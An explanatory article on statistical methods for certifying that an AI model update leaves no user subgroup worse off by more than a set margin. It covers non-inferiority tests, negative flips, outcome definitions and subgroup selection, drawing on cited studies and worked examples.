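# Certifying that a model update does not harm any user subgroup

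## Why a test that finds no harm does not show there is none

Developers of AI models replace one version with another several times a year, and each change affects everyone who uses the service. Before replacing the current version (the incumbent) with an updated one (the candidate), a developer can try to show that no subgroup will end up worse off by more than a stated amount. A subgroup is a set of users, or of their requests, that share a stated characteristic such as language, age or disability. Before seeing any data, the developer sets the largest loss it will accept for each subgroup, called the non-inferiority margin. The candidate is certified if the evidence then shows, at a stated error rate, that every listed subgroup's loss is below its margin. The method comes from medicine, where a non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is not unacceptably worse than an existing one.

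An average over all users cannot show that an update harms no subgroup. Suppose an update raises scores by 1 point for 98% of users and lowers them by 10 points for the other 2%. The average rises by 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.78 points, so a developer who looks only at the average sees a modest success.

In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) used records of 78,475 emergency department visits to test the effect of adding laboratory results to a model that predicts which patients will need admission. They compared the updated model with the same kind of model retrained on the old inputs. When each model flagged the riskiest 20% of visits, the updated model caught 38.4% of all admitted patients and the retrained model caught 35.9%. Among admitted patients who had no laboratory results yet, the updated model caught only 4.2%, compared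 with 18.8% for the retrained model. The overall rate still rose because these patients made up only about 8.5% of admissions, and their loss of 14.6 points was outweighed by a gain of 4.1 points among the other admitted patients. Results from a second hospital's records were nearly the same.

Language models show the same cancellation. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 benchmark questions to successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score on an instruction-following benchmark rose by 1.9 points, while performance got reliably worse on 8.3% of its prompts. The study measured prompts rather than users, so it does not show that the losses fell on any one kind of user. Losses can, however, fall more heavily on some users than others. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares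 models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The share of test items lost during post-training ranged from 8.0% in the best-resourced languages to 25.4% in the least-resourced ones.

### Testing for harm

Breaking the results down by subgroup introduces a different problem, noise. In an invented example, an assistant serves 20 user groups. The incumbent succeeds on 80% of tasks, and exactly one of the two versions succeeds on 10% of tasks (the discordance rate). The margin is 2 percentage points. Differences are candidate minus incumbent, so a negative number is a loss.

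Suppose that, unknown to the developer, the candidate solves 75% of tasks from one of the 20 groups, 5 points less than the incumbent. The developer runs both versions on the same 150 tasks from that group and can expect about 11 that only the incumbent solves and about 4 that only the candidate solves. Another 150 tasks would give somewhat different counts. The standard error measures how far the estimated difference typically falls from the true one because of this variation. Here it is roughly √(0.10/150), or 2.6 points.

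A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the analyst treats as true until the data are hard to reconcile with it. In an ordinary test for harm, the null hypothesis is that there is no harm. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind for language models. It uses only the tasks on which the old and new versions disagree. If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one, so a large enough surplus in favor of the old version is evidence that the new one is worse.

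A test for harm can go wrong in two ways. A type I error is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, which here means raising a false alarm about a harmless candidate. A type II error is failing to reject a null hypothesis that is false, which here means missing a real loss. The analyst sets the type I error rate directly, but the type II error rate depends on the size of the loss and the amount of data. In the running example, the type I error rate is 2.5%, one-sided, meaning that only an observed loss can lead to rejection. Power is the probability of avoiding a type II error, that is, of detecting a loss of a given size if it exists.

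With 150 tasks, the test flags harm only if the estimated difference falls below −1.96 × 2.6, or about −5.1 points. The true difference is −5, so the estimate is about equally likely to fall on either side of that threshold. The power formula that Kübler and colleagues give yields 0.49, which means the test misses a loss two and a half times the margin about half the time.

With fewer tasks, the test may be unable to detect any harm. Fifty tasks would produce about five disagreements. Even if all five went against the candidate, the coin-toss probability of that would be 1 in 32, or 3.1%, which is above the 2.5% threshold, so the candidate would pass.

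Real test suites often miss real changes in the harm rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the power of eight AI safety suites to detect a halving of the harm rate, for a model that behaves unsafely on 1% of prompts. Power ranged from 14.9% for a suite of 250 prompts to 59.3% for one of 2,100. These figures are for detecting an improvement, but I expect few readers would be reassured by "no significant change" on a suite that misses a halving most of the time.

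A 95% confidence interval makes the weakness easier to see. It is a range around the estimate, calculated so that 95% of such ranges would contain the true difference if the evaluation were repeated many times. If the developer's 150 tasks give an estimate of −4 points, the interval runs from about −9.1 to +1.1. It includes zero, so the harm is not statistically significant, but it also includes a loss of 9 points.

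### Reversing the burden of proof

A non-inferiority trial changes the null hypothesis to one of harm, which the data must overturn. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) defines the null hypothesis as the new drug being worse than the existing one by at least a specified margin. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, remark that this seems backwards, since the "null" hypothesis contains a specific difference and the alternative sounds like nothing much happened.

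The analyst can test for non-inferiority with the same confidence interval as before. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) explains how in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). The whole 95% interval must lie above zero to show that a new drug is better, but only above minus the margin to show that it is non-inferior. In the running example, the lower limit must therefore be above −2. The interval runs from −9.1 to +1.1, so it does not show non-inferiority.

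Changing the null hypothesis also changes what the two errors mean. A type I error now means declaring non-inferiority for a candidate whose loss reaches or exceeds the margin, so the 2.5% level limits the chance of wrongly releasing such a candidate. A type II error means refusing to certify a harmless candidate. A shortage of data therefore makes an unnecessary delay for the developer more likely, but the limit on the error that hurts users stays fixed.

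Even if the estimated difference across the 150 tasks is exactly zero, the interval runs from −5.1 to +5.1 and the candidate gets no certificate. The FDA guidance includes a case like this among its worked outcomes. This failure is not a finding of harm, because, as Schumi and Wittes stress, the opposite of "non-inferior" is only "not non-inferior".

A certified update can also cause a real loss. With nearly 8,000 tasks, the developer might get an interval from −1.8 to −0.4. The candidate is then non-inferior at a margin of 2, but it is also statistically significantly worse than the incumbent. Both can be true because the margin permits losses smaller than itself, so a certificate can be no stronger than the argument for its margin.

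Drug companies mostly run non-inferiority trials to show that a new drug works at all, in diseases where giving patients a placebo would be unethical, so the method borrowed from medicine does not carry over exactly. Testing a model update corresponds to an aim the EMA treats separately, which is to show that a new treatment "is not worse by more than a clinically acceptable amount".

### Three release rules

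*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares three rules that a developer might follow. Here d is the estimated difference, s is its standard error, m is the margin, and z is the multiplier for the error rate (1.96 for 2.5%, 1.645 for 5%).

- Point-estimate rule: release if d ≥ −m. Uncertainty plays no part.
- No-detected-harm rule: release if d + zs ≥ −m. The developer holds back only when even the upper confidence limit is below −m.
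- Non-inferiority rule: release if d − zs ≥ −m. The lower confidence limit has to clear −m.

The no-detected-harm rule and the non-inferiority rule differ only in the sign in front of zs. Zhang and colleagues work through a case with a true loss of 0.20, a margin (which they call the tolerance) of 0.05, a standard error of 0.10 and a 5% error rate. The loss is therefore four times what the developer said it would accept. Under the no-detected-harm rule, the estimate has to reach −0.05 − 0.1645 = −0.2145. This threshold is below the true difference of −0.20, so the developer releases the candidate with probability about 0.558. Under the non-inferiority rule, the threshold is −0.05 + 0.1645 = +0.1145, which is more than three standard errors above the true difference, and the probability of release is about 0.00083. Under the point-estimate rule, it is roughly 0.067.

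Fewer tasks mean a larger standard error, which lowers the bar under the no-detected-harm rule and raises it under the non-inferiority rule. With 150 tasks in the running example, the bars are −7.1 and +3.1 points, so the candidate would have to beat the incumbent by 3.1 points in the sample to be certified under the non-inferiority rule. The table gives the probability of release for one group, using the normal approximation.

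| Tasks | True loss of 5 points: point-estimate rule | True loss of 5 points: no-detected-harm rule | True loss of 5 points: non-inferiority rule | No true change: non-inferiority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12% | 79% | 0.1% | 12% |
| 600 | 1% | 36% | under 0.1% | 34% |
| 2,400 | under 0.1% | 0.4% | under 0.1% | 87% |

The 79% is higher than the 51% that the ordinary test for harm missed, because the no-detected-harm rule is even more lenient. The ordinary test detects harm when the whole interval is below zero, while the no-detected-harm rule requires the whole interval to be below −2.

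A developer who wants to ship an update has an incentive to test less under the no-detected-harm rule, because less testing can improve the chance of passing. Under the non-inferiority rule, more testing improves that chance if the update is harmless.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rules by simulation, with 512 observations per group, a tolerance of 0.02, a true loss of 0.022 and a 5% target. For a single group, the no-detected-harm rule accepted the harmful candidate in 92.7% of trials, the point-estimate rule in 41.2% and an exact non-inferiority test in 2.9%. A loss this close to the tolerance is about the hardest to detect, so the 92.7% is near the worst case. With 32 groups, one of them harmed, the no-detected-harm rule's acceptance rate rose to 99.7%, because the usual correction for running many tests requires stronger evidence to flag any one group.

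*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) provides the best evidence of how far apart the rules are on real models. Singh studied models that a vendor had compressed to reduce the cost of running them. Of 309 comparisons between a compressed model and its original on one task, 19 (6.1%) showed a statistically detectable difference. A developer who accepted "no significant difference" as sufficient would have passed the other 290, but Singh could certify only 53 of the 309 (17.2%) as equivalent within 2 points. The equivalence test is two-sided, so it rules out large gains as well as large losses, but this cannot explain much of the gap between 290 and 53. Most of the comparisons had too few items to establish either a difference or equivalence.

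Developers rarely provide enough information to check a claim of no harm. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none stated a numerical margin in advance. He does not call any of the claims false, and several are probably true. In a related field, Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, similarly ask anyone who claims that an update narrowed the gap between groups to state an explicit decision margin and report each group's performance separately.

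One argument for the no-detected-harm rule is that it seldom blocks a good update, while the non-inferiority rule blocks many. In the table, a candidate that changes nothing fails the non-inferiority rule 88% of the time on 150 tasks, counting only one group out of 20. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem when they tested their procedure on small networks that read handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 certification images per digit and a tolerance of 3 points. Every candidate failed, including those from a second round of training that had raised average accuracy, so the incumbent stayed in place each time.

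## Define the harm and the comparison

Before comparing an interval with a margin, a developer has to decide what the interval measures. Nobody can test the claim that "the assistant will not get worse for Welsh speakers" without knowing what counts as worse, on which requests, and how to treat refusals. Medical statisticians call the full definition of what a trial sets out to measure its estimand. For a model update, a developer needs to specify all five parts of the estimand that the EMA lists for trials: the population, the treatments, the outcome, the summary that turns many outcomes into one number, and the handling of events that disturb the comparison, such as a patient switching drugs.

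### Writing a claim that data can settle

The outcome measured should be what the user receives, since many changes inside a system never reach the user. *RAGFlip* (2026) covers question-answering systems in which a search component fetches passages and a language model answers from them. Each of three newer search components failed to find relevant passages for 125 to 156 questions on which the old one had succeeded. Only 15% to 21% of those failures turned a right answer into a wrong one. In most of the other cases, the language model's answer was wrong both before and after the change.

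How strictly to score the outcome depends on who or what will use it. Xu and Wu scored the same replies to instruction-following prompts in two ways. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score fell by 3.9 points when the format had to be exact and by 0.04 points when scoring ignored surface formatting. A program that parses the reply may break on a stray symbol that a human reader would not notice, so both figures can be right for different users.

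The evaluation should compare the incumbent as people now use it with the candidate as they would receive it, including prompts, tools and settings. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, changed only the model in a system that grades how well search results match a query. Moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with human graders from 55.8% to 35.6% under one prompt but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% under another. Testing the candidate with a prompt it won't use in service could therefore show an improvement where users would get a decline, or the reverse.

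Defining the population of tasks includes deciding how to weight them as well as which ones to include. Suppose a tenth of a group's users send 90% of its requests, and the candidate is 2 points better for them and 10 points worse for everyone else. The group then gains 0.8 points when results are averaged over requests but loses 8.8 when they are averaged over users. Both averages are valid, so a developer who chooses between them after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the answer it prefers.

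The EMA insists that the summary measure correspond to the margin. A fall in success rate from 80% to 78% is a loss of 2 percentage points and a 10% increase in failures. For a group that starts at 95%, the same 2-point loss would mean 40% more failures. The developer has to state the acceptable loss in the units of the analysis.

Leaving refusals out of the comparison can make a worse model look better. If the incumbent solves 80 of 100 tasks, and the candidate refuses 10 and solves 76 of the other 90, the candidate's success rate on answered tasks is 84.4%. That looks like a gain of 4.4 percentage points, although users got four fewer solved tasks. Xu and Wu avoid this by counting refusals, unreadable formats and cut-off replies as failures. But some refusals are correct, and the definition has to allow for them. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes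 a way to train a model to abstain from questions that have no answer. It scores correct abstentions on those questions, and separately limits how many previously correct answers the new abstentions may replace.

Retries can hide a loss. The EMA warns of a similar problem in drug trials, where patients on the weaker drug may take more additional medication, which makes the two drugs look alike. Suppose the incumbent solves 80% of tasks at the first attempt and the candidate 75%, and every user whose first attempt fails tries once more and succeeds 70% of the time. The final success rates are 94% and 92.5%. The loss has shrunk from 5 points to 1.5, which is within the margin, and the final rates leave out the users' extra effort. A developer may have good reason to care mainly about the final result, but it should then report the number of retries as a separate outcome.

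In a live experiment, users can also switch back to the incumbent or leave. If the analyst credits the candidate with what a user later achieved on the incumbent, the two versions will look more similar than they are. If the analyst counts only the users who stayed, a candidate will look better if it drives away the people it serves badly. Counting everyone who started and treating departure as a failure prevents this. Tests on stored requests avoid the problem because nobody can leave.

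For one of the 20 groups in the running example, a testable claim might be that the share of requests resolved in the first reply is less than 2 percentage points lower for the candidate than for the incumbent. Both versions run under production settings on the same requests, one drawn at random from each of the group's users over the past three months. Wrongful refusals, cut-off replies and unreadable output count as failures.

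### Tasks that used to work

That claim concerns the group's average, and an average can stay the same while many individual tasks stop working. Suppose the developer runs both versions on 1,000 of the group's tasks and gets these counts:

| | Candidate succeeds | Candidate fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent succeeds | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Incumbent fails | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

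Both versions succeed on 80% of the group's 1,000 tasks. The standard error is √(0.10/1,000), or 1 point, so the interval for the change in success rate runs from −1.96 to +1.96 points, and the group just passes at a margin of 2. But 50 tasks that used to succeed now fail, which researchers call negative flips. They make up 5% of all tasks, or 6.25% of the tasks the incumbent solved. Published rates use both denominators, so comparing them requires checking which one each paper uses.

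If r is the discordance rate and d is the candidate's success rate minus the current version's, the share of newly failed tasks is (r − d)/2. With r at 10%, a candidate that gains 2 points newly fails 4% of tasks, and one that loses 2 points newly fails 6%. This share therefore depends much more on how differently the two versions behave than on which is better on average.

Concern about flips began with research on people who work alongside a model and learn when to trust it. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a more accurate update can make such a team perform worse if it introduces errors in cases the person has stopped checking. They proposed penalizing new errors during retraining.

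In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models. When they moved from Llama 1 to Llama 2, accuracy on a multiple-choice test of language understanding barely changed, from 72.74% to 72.91%, but on 10.27% of the questions the old version was right and the new one was wrong. To reduce these new failures, they retrained the small set of task-specific weights added to the new model. Wherever the model in training predicted the wrong token, they trained it toward the old version's predictions, and elsewhere toward the new version's. This cut the share of newly failed questions to 6.1% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. On the same test, the method did not help with an update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, which had already gained 8 points, and the share of newly failed questions rose slightly.

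Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured flips across several families of small open models. The table shows their results for five updates on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. "Lost" is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version got wrong.

| Update | MMLU-Pro: change in accuracy (points) | MMLU-Pro: lost | GSM8K: change in accuracy (points) | GSM8K: lost |
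|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 → 3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 → v0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2 → 2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

On MMLU-Pro, every updated model got wrong at least 24% of the questions its predecessor had answered correctly, even when the update raised accuracy by 14 points. Part of this loss is probably one guess replacing another, because the models had to answer without working through the question and Llama 3 got only 951 of 3,000 right.

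Repeated runs help separate real changes from luck. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) gave Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 the same 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points, with 11.0% of questions reliably better and 10.3% reliably worse. Sheng and Lu found that 277 of 3,000 questions, or 9.2%, newly failed for the same pair, so guessing does not seem to have inflated their total much. A single run is less reliable for identifying which questions changed. In Cacioli's comparison, it missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were not reliable.

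These models are small and mostly from 2024, but newer commercial models also flip. In Xu and Wu's nine comparisons between recent GPT versions, performance got reliably worse on 4.4% to 15.0% of questions. They deliberately chose benchmarks on which the models sometimes fail, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower.

If a developer could predict the flips, it could send those requests to the old version. Sheng and Lu tried several warning signals, including the new model's confidence and measures of how far its output had moved from the old model's. None worked across all tasks and updates. On MMLU-Pro, among questions the old model was known to have answered correctly, low confidence ranked a flipped question above an unflipped one 82% to 85% of the time. Without that knowledge, which a live service seldom has, the figure was 59% to 63%. Routing the riskiest 10% of requests to the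 old model clearly improved accuracy in only one of the three cases they tested, by 1.8 points on a set of 164 programming problems.

How much a flip matters depends on whether the user will send the same task again. Someone who asks new questions every day gets equally good service before and after an update that breaks 5% of tasks and fixes another 5%. Someone who runs the same report every Monday may find that it no longer works, and a fix to a different task does little to make up for that.

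### How many users an update harms

The developer could count flips in the table because it ran both versions on every task. In a live experiment, each user gets only one version, so nobody sees that user's outcome under the other. Kallus (2022) studied what we can learn from such an experiment about the fraction of people harmed, meaning those who would succeed under the old treatment and fail under the new one, in *What's the Harm?*.

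Suppose half the users in an experiment get the incumbent, half get the candidate, and 80% succeed in each half. The update could harm nobody, if the same people would succeed under both versions. It could also harm 20% of users and help another 20%, if everyone who fails under the candidate would have succeeded under the incumbent. Both cases produce the same two averages, so a larger experiment would measure those averages more precisely but would not show which case is true.

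The averages do set limits. Write p₀ for the success rate under the incumbent and p₁ for the rate under the candidate. Everyone harmed would succeed under the incumbent and fail under the candidate, so the fraction harmed cannot exceed p₀ or 1 − p₁, whichever is smaller. If the success rate falls, the update must harm at least p₀ − p₁. Hence

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ fraction harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

Kallus proved that the averages alone cannot give a tighter range, but that information about the users can. The analyst works out the limits for each type of user and then averages them. Suppose three quarters of the users have easy tasks, on which both versions always succeed, and the rest have hard tasks, on which each version succeeds 20% of the time. The overall rate is still 80%, but the update cannot harm anyone in the easy group and can harm at most 20% of the hard group. The upper limit therefore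 falls from 20% of all users to 5%.

The lower limit can also rise. Kallus reanalyzed a French trial of job counseling in which switching from private to public counseling would have slightly raised the average re-employment rate. Based on the averages alone, the switch might have harmed nobody. Once he took participants' characteristics into account, the lower limit was above zero even after allowing for sampling error, so some people who would have found work within six months under the private program would not have done so under the public one.

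A developer can run a stored request through both versions of a model, but it cannot observe the same user spending the same month with each version. For outcomes such as finishing a course or canceling a subscription, an experiment comparing the versions can therefore estimate the average effect on each subgroup and put limits on the fraction of users harmed, but it cannot determine exactly how many were harmed.

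### When the gap between groups narrows

Fairness audits often measure the gap between groups instead of how well each group fares, but a change in the gap does not show whether either group got better or worse. Suppose the incumbent succeeds on 88% of one group's tasks and 80% of another's, and the candidate succeeds on 83% and 80%. The gap shrinks from 8 points to 3 only because the better-served group does worse. If the candidate instead succeeded on 92% and 82%, both groups would gain and the gap would widen to 10 points.

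A change in the gap is also hard to measure. Ceross and Zhu simulated models that were updated over ten reporting periods. In each period, they ran the updated model and the unchanged original on the same fresh, labeled cases from two groups. For each model, they calculated the absolute gap between the groups' true-positive rates (the share of real positive cases that the model flags). They subtracted the original's gap from the updated model's and averaged the result over the ten periods, so a negative number means that updating reduced the gap. They did the same for false-positive rates. Because the data were simulated, they could compute the true change and repeat each audit many times to see how often its conclusion was right.

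Ignoring the sign of the gap introduces a bias. If both groups have a true rate of 50%, the true gap is zero, but almost any sample will show some difference, and its absolute value is always positive. With 500 cases from one group and 2,000 from the other, the average measured gap is 1.99 points. If the updated model has true rates of 50% and 55%, the gap is large enough that the bias nearly vanishes, and the average measured gap is 5.04 points. The expected measured increase is therefore 3.05 points, when the true increase is 5. Averaging over ten periods reduces the noise but not the bias, so the intervals narrow around the wrong value. In 2,000 simulated audits of this case, a standard type of 95% interval contained the true increase only 12% of the time, although 58% of the audits still correctly declared an increase.

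Ceross and Zhu then compared two ways of drawing the interval. Both use the bootstrap, which resamples the data thousands of times to see how much the estimate varies. The percentile interval takes the middle 95% of the resampled estimates, while the basic interval reflects that range about the original estimate. The two have the same width and use the same data. Across 2,000 audits of true-positive rates, with 1,250 cases per period and a margin of 0.5 points, they performed as follows:

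| | Percentile interval | Basic interval |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals containing the true change (target 95%) | 92.20% | 84.55% |
| Correct verdicts | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong verdicts | 3 | 43 |
| Wrong verdicts that declared a reduced disparity | 0 | 13 |
| No verdict | 1,919 | 1,581 |

The basic interval was wrong in 10.3% of its verdicts, compared with 3.7% for the percentile interval. An auditor under pressure to report something would still be tempted to use it, because it produced a verdict about five times as often. In 13 audits, it would have led the auditor to announce that updating had reduced the disparity by more than half a point when it had not. The basic interval had higher coverage in 19 of 64 other simulated configurations, so the percentile interval is not always the better choice. All the models in the repeated-history audits were simple logistic regressions, so these error rates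 may not apply to language models.

Ceross and Zhu note that the gap is unbiased as long as it keeps its sign, so a developer could avoid some of this difficulty by naming the better-served group in advance and always subtracting in the same order. The gap would still be noisier than a single group's change because it combines the errors from two groups. With 150 tasks from each group in the running example, the standard error rises from 2.6 points to 3.7.

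The choice of population also matters. Ceross and Zhu applied fixed employment-prediction models to US census records of Black and white people in 29 states. When every record counted equally, updating narrowed the gap in false-positive rates between the two groups by 0.69 points. When they weighted each record by the number of people it represented, the gap widened by 0.53 points, although no prediction had changed. The false-positive rate for Black people rose by 0.56 points under equal weighting, even though the gap narrowed, and by 1.06 points under population weighting.

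### Matching the claim to the purpose

A promise that no group will be served worse by more than a stated amount is a claim about each group's average, so the certificate should test those averages. Passing that test does not stop the gap between groups from growing. If the best-served group gains 6 points and the worst-served loses 1.5, both pass at a margin of 2, but the gap widens by 7.5 points. A developer or regulator worried about an update adding to existing inequality should test the gap as well. They should also publish each group's level beside the gap, because otherwise the developer could pass the gap test by making the service worse for the best-served group.

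A limit on negative flips suits customers who have built software or routines around particular tasks. It works best when those tasks are agreed in advance and run several times on each version. A limit that covered everything a model does would block many good updates. For example, the Gemma update in the table gained 14 points on MMLU-Pro but got wrong a quarter of the questions the old version had answered correctly.

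## Choose the subgroups the certificate will cover

Almost no update could pass if the certificate had to cover every possible set of users or requests. A single user would count as a subgroup, and so would the set of tasks that the incumbent solved and the candidate fails. In the example of 1,000 tasks with no change in the average, that set contains 50 tasks, and the success rate on them falls from 100% to 0%.

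Even ordinary traits soon define too many groups to test. Ten yes-or-no traits give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, or 3¹⁰ = 59,049 groups if groups may leave some traits unspecified. In the running example, a harmless candidate needs about 2,400 tasks to have an 87% chance of passing in one group, so testing all 1,024 combinations that thoroughly would take about 2.5 million tasks. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives a European example with three yes-or-no traits, three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which produce 2,592 groups without including age.

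A certificate therefore has to specify either a list of groups or a class of groups defined by a simple rule, such as every age range that covers at least 5% of users. A minimum size alone is not enough, because the 50 newly failed tasks are 5% of the 1,000 and would meet it. The rule has to use characteristics that the developer can determine without looking at the results.

Updates that change very little are an exception. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses the fact that two versions can differ in accuracy only on inputs where they give different answers. If they disagree on 0.1% of traffic, they disagree on at most 1% of inputs in any group that makes up at least 10% of traffic. So no group of that size, even one nobody has thought of, can lose more than 1 percentage point of accuracy. If the versions disagree on 10% of traffic, this limit on the loss rises to 100 points.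 The argument also requires identical answers to get identical scores, which holds for classification but not necessarily for open-ended text that a judge grades.

Some fairness criteria avoid a hard minimum size by multiplying each group's shortfall by its share of the data. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for small groups. Suppose a model is right 15% of the time for one group and 85% overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007, which passes at a tolerance of 0.01. If the developer collects more data from the group and its share rises to 20%, the weighted gap becomes 0.14 and the model fails, although it treats the group no worse than before. A stated minimum size also leaves out small groups, but readers of the certificate can see which ones.

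### Which groups to name

Discrimination law provides a starting point. The UK's Equality Act 2010, for example, lists nine protected characteristics, including age, disability, race and sex. But the people an update harms may not share a protected characteristic. In the emergency department study by Siddappa and colleagues, the update harmed patients who had no laboratory results yet.

That group was predictable from the update, which added laboratory results to the model's inputs. For any planned change, a developer can similarly ask who lacks the new input or depends on what is being removed. For example, changing the mix of training languages puts speakers of the reduced languages at risk, and a stricter refusal policy does the same to people with legitimate questions on sensitive subjects.

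The certificate should also cover groups the update is not aimed at. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) fine-tuned language models for particular subjects or policies and counted the answers that changed on multiple-choice questions from eleven domains. Only about 7% to 36% of the changed answers fell within the intended area. One medical update changed 9.9% of the model's answers outside medicine, and 7.7% switched between right and wrong. Accuracy outside medicine still rose by 1.1 points, so a check of overall accuracy would not have revealed a problem.

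Groups that earlier updates hurt also belong on the list. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of test cases, drawn from core workflows and previously observed failures, to be rerun whenever the model, prompts or document collection changes. Past failures help identify which groups to name, but a test that uses only cases the incumbent failed cannot detect harm, because the candidate cannot do worse on them. The certificate therefore needs a fresh random sample of each group's requests.

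Intersections matter because losses and gains can cancel out when users are grouped by a single trait. Suppose an assistant's users fall into four equally large groups, older and younger speakers of Welsh and older and younger speakers of English. The candidate loses 5 points for older Welsh speakers and younger English speakers, and gains 5 for the other two groups. The average change is then zero for each age group and each language. Testing every combination is rarely practical, so the developer has to choose the ones with some reason for concern, such as older people who use the assistant in a language with little training data.

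Groups can also be defined by task, such as requests for help with a benefits claim. The developer can identify the group from the request and needs no personal data. But a task group mixes different people, so an update could leave the average for benefits claims unchanged while making the assistant worse for claimants who write in a second language.

The developer should fix the list of subgroups before seeing how the candidate performs. Usama and Qadir have the developer commit to the area the update is intended to change before training, by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the definition. Without such a commitment, a developer could draw the boundary around whatever changed and report that nothing changed outside it. A developer could also redraw subgroups this way. For example, lowering a group's minimum age from 65 to 60 can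 add enough unaffected users to bring the group's loss within the margin.

### When membership is unknown

Users can report their own membership in a subgroup, but a certificate based on self-report covers only those who do. If a third of disabled users report their disability, the other two thirds are counted among everyone else. The two groups may differ in ways that matter. For example, disabled users who rely on assistive software may be more likely to report.

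The alternative is to infer membership, for example from the language or wording of a request. Usama and Qadir allow three ways to decide whether an input belongs to a region, all of which can be used for subgroups: a rule, a plain-language description applied by a fixed judge, or a learned score with a fixed cutoff. The decision should depend only on the user or the request. If it depended on either version's reply, the developer might compare the two versions on different sets of people.

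Inference makes mistakes, and mistakes dilute a loss. If a share v of the people labeled as members really are members, the measured change is

v × (change for members) + (1 − v) × (change for the non-members labeled by mistake).

Suppose the classifier recognizes 90% of members and wrongly labels 5% of everyone else. The candidate loses 5 points for members and changes nothing for others. If the classifier's errors are unrelated to how well the assistant works, the developer will measure the following losses:

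| Group's share of users | Labeled members who really belong | Measured loss (true loss: 5 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 4.7 points |
| 20% | 82% | 4.1 points |
| 5% | 49% | 2.4 points |
| 1% | 15% | 0.8 points |

For the smallest group, the measured loss of 0.8 points is well within the 2-point margin. More data would only narrow the interval around 0.8 and make the developer more confident in a false certificate.

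The developer can correct for dilution by checking the classifier on a sample of users whose membership is known. For the 5% group, v is 0.49, so if nothing changes for non-members, the measured loss must be below about 1 point to show that the true loss is below 2. Halving the margin requires about four times as many tasks. The correction also fails if the classifier misses the members who are hurt most. A classifier trained on standard Welsh might miss people who write in dialect, and the candidate might also perform poorly for them. It is often more honest to certify the observable group, "requests that our classifier labels as Welsh", than to say the certificate covers "Welsh speakers".

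### Who bears the burden of proof

A list of named groups will miss some groups, so statisticians have developed methods that search a whole class of groups. These methods differ in where they place the burden of proof.

Himmelreich and colleagues describe an optimist, whose null hypothesis is that the model performs well enough for every group, and a pessimist, whose null hypothesis is that it fails at least one. The optimist applies the no-detected-harm rule to every group at once, and the pessimist does the same with the non-inferiority rule.

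An audit with an optimistic null hypothesis that finds no failing group has therefore not certified the model.

### Bounds that hold for every group at once

In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) give a method for each position. They call the pessimist's task certifying and the optimist's flagging. Both methods start from the difference between a group's average on some measure and a target. For a model update, the measure could be the candidate's score minus the incumbent's on each task, with a target of zero.

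In certifying, the null hypothesis for each group is that its performance is at or beyond the tolerance, which in the running example means a loss of 2 points or more. The auditor can reject it by computing a lower limit for every group as follows:

1. Estimate the difference in every group in the class.
2. Resample the data with replacement many times, and each time record the largest deviation in any group between the new estimate and the original. The deviations are scaled so that tiny groups do not dominate.
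3. Take the value that 95% of these largest deviations stay below.
4. Subtract that value from each group's estimate, after adjusting for the group's size.

With enough data, there is a 95% probability that all the lower limits are correct at once. The auditor can therefore look through them freely and certify every group whose limit is above −2. The class of groups can even be infinite if the rule that defines it is simple enough, as with all ranges of one variable or all rectangles in several variables.

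Cherian and Candès tested this on simulated prediction intervals designed to contain the true value 90% of the time on average. Across 1,275 ranges of the input variable, they could state with 95% confidence that coverage was at least 80.2% in every range of width 1 and at least 83.0% in every range of width 2. The guarantee is less reliable with little data. In another simulation, the limits should all have held together in 90% of trials. They did in only 81% to 85% of trials with 100 to 400 observations, and in about 88% with 800 or 1,600.

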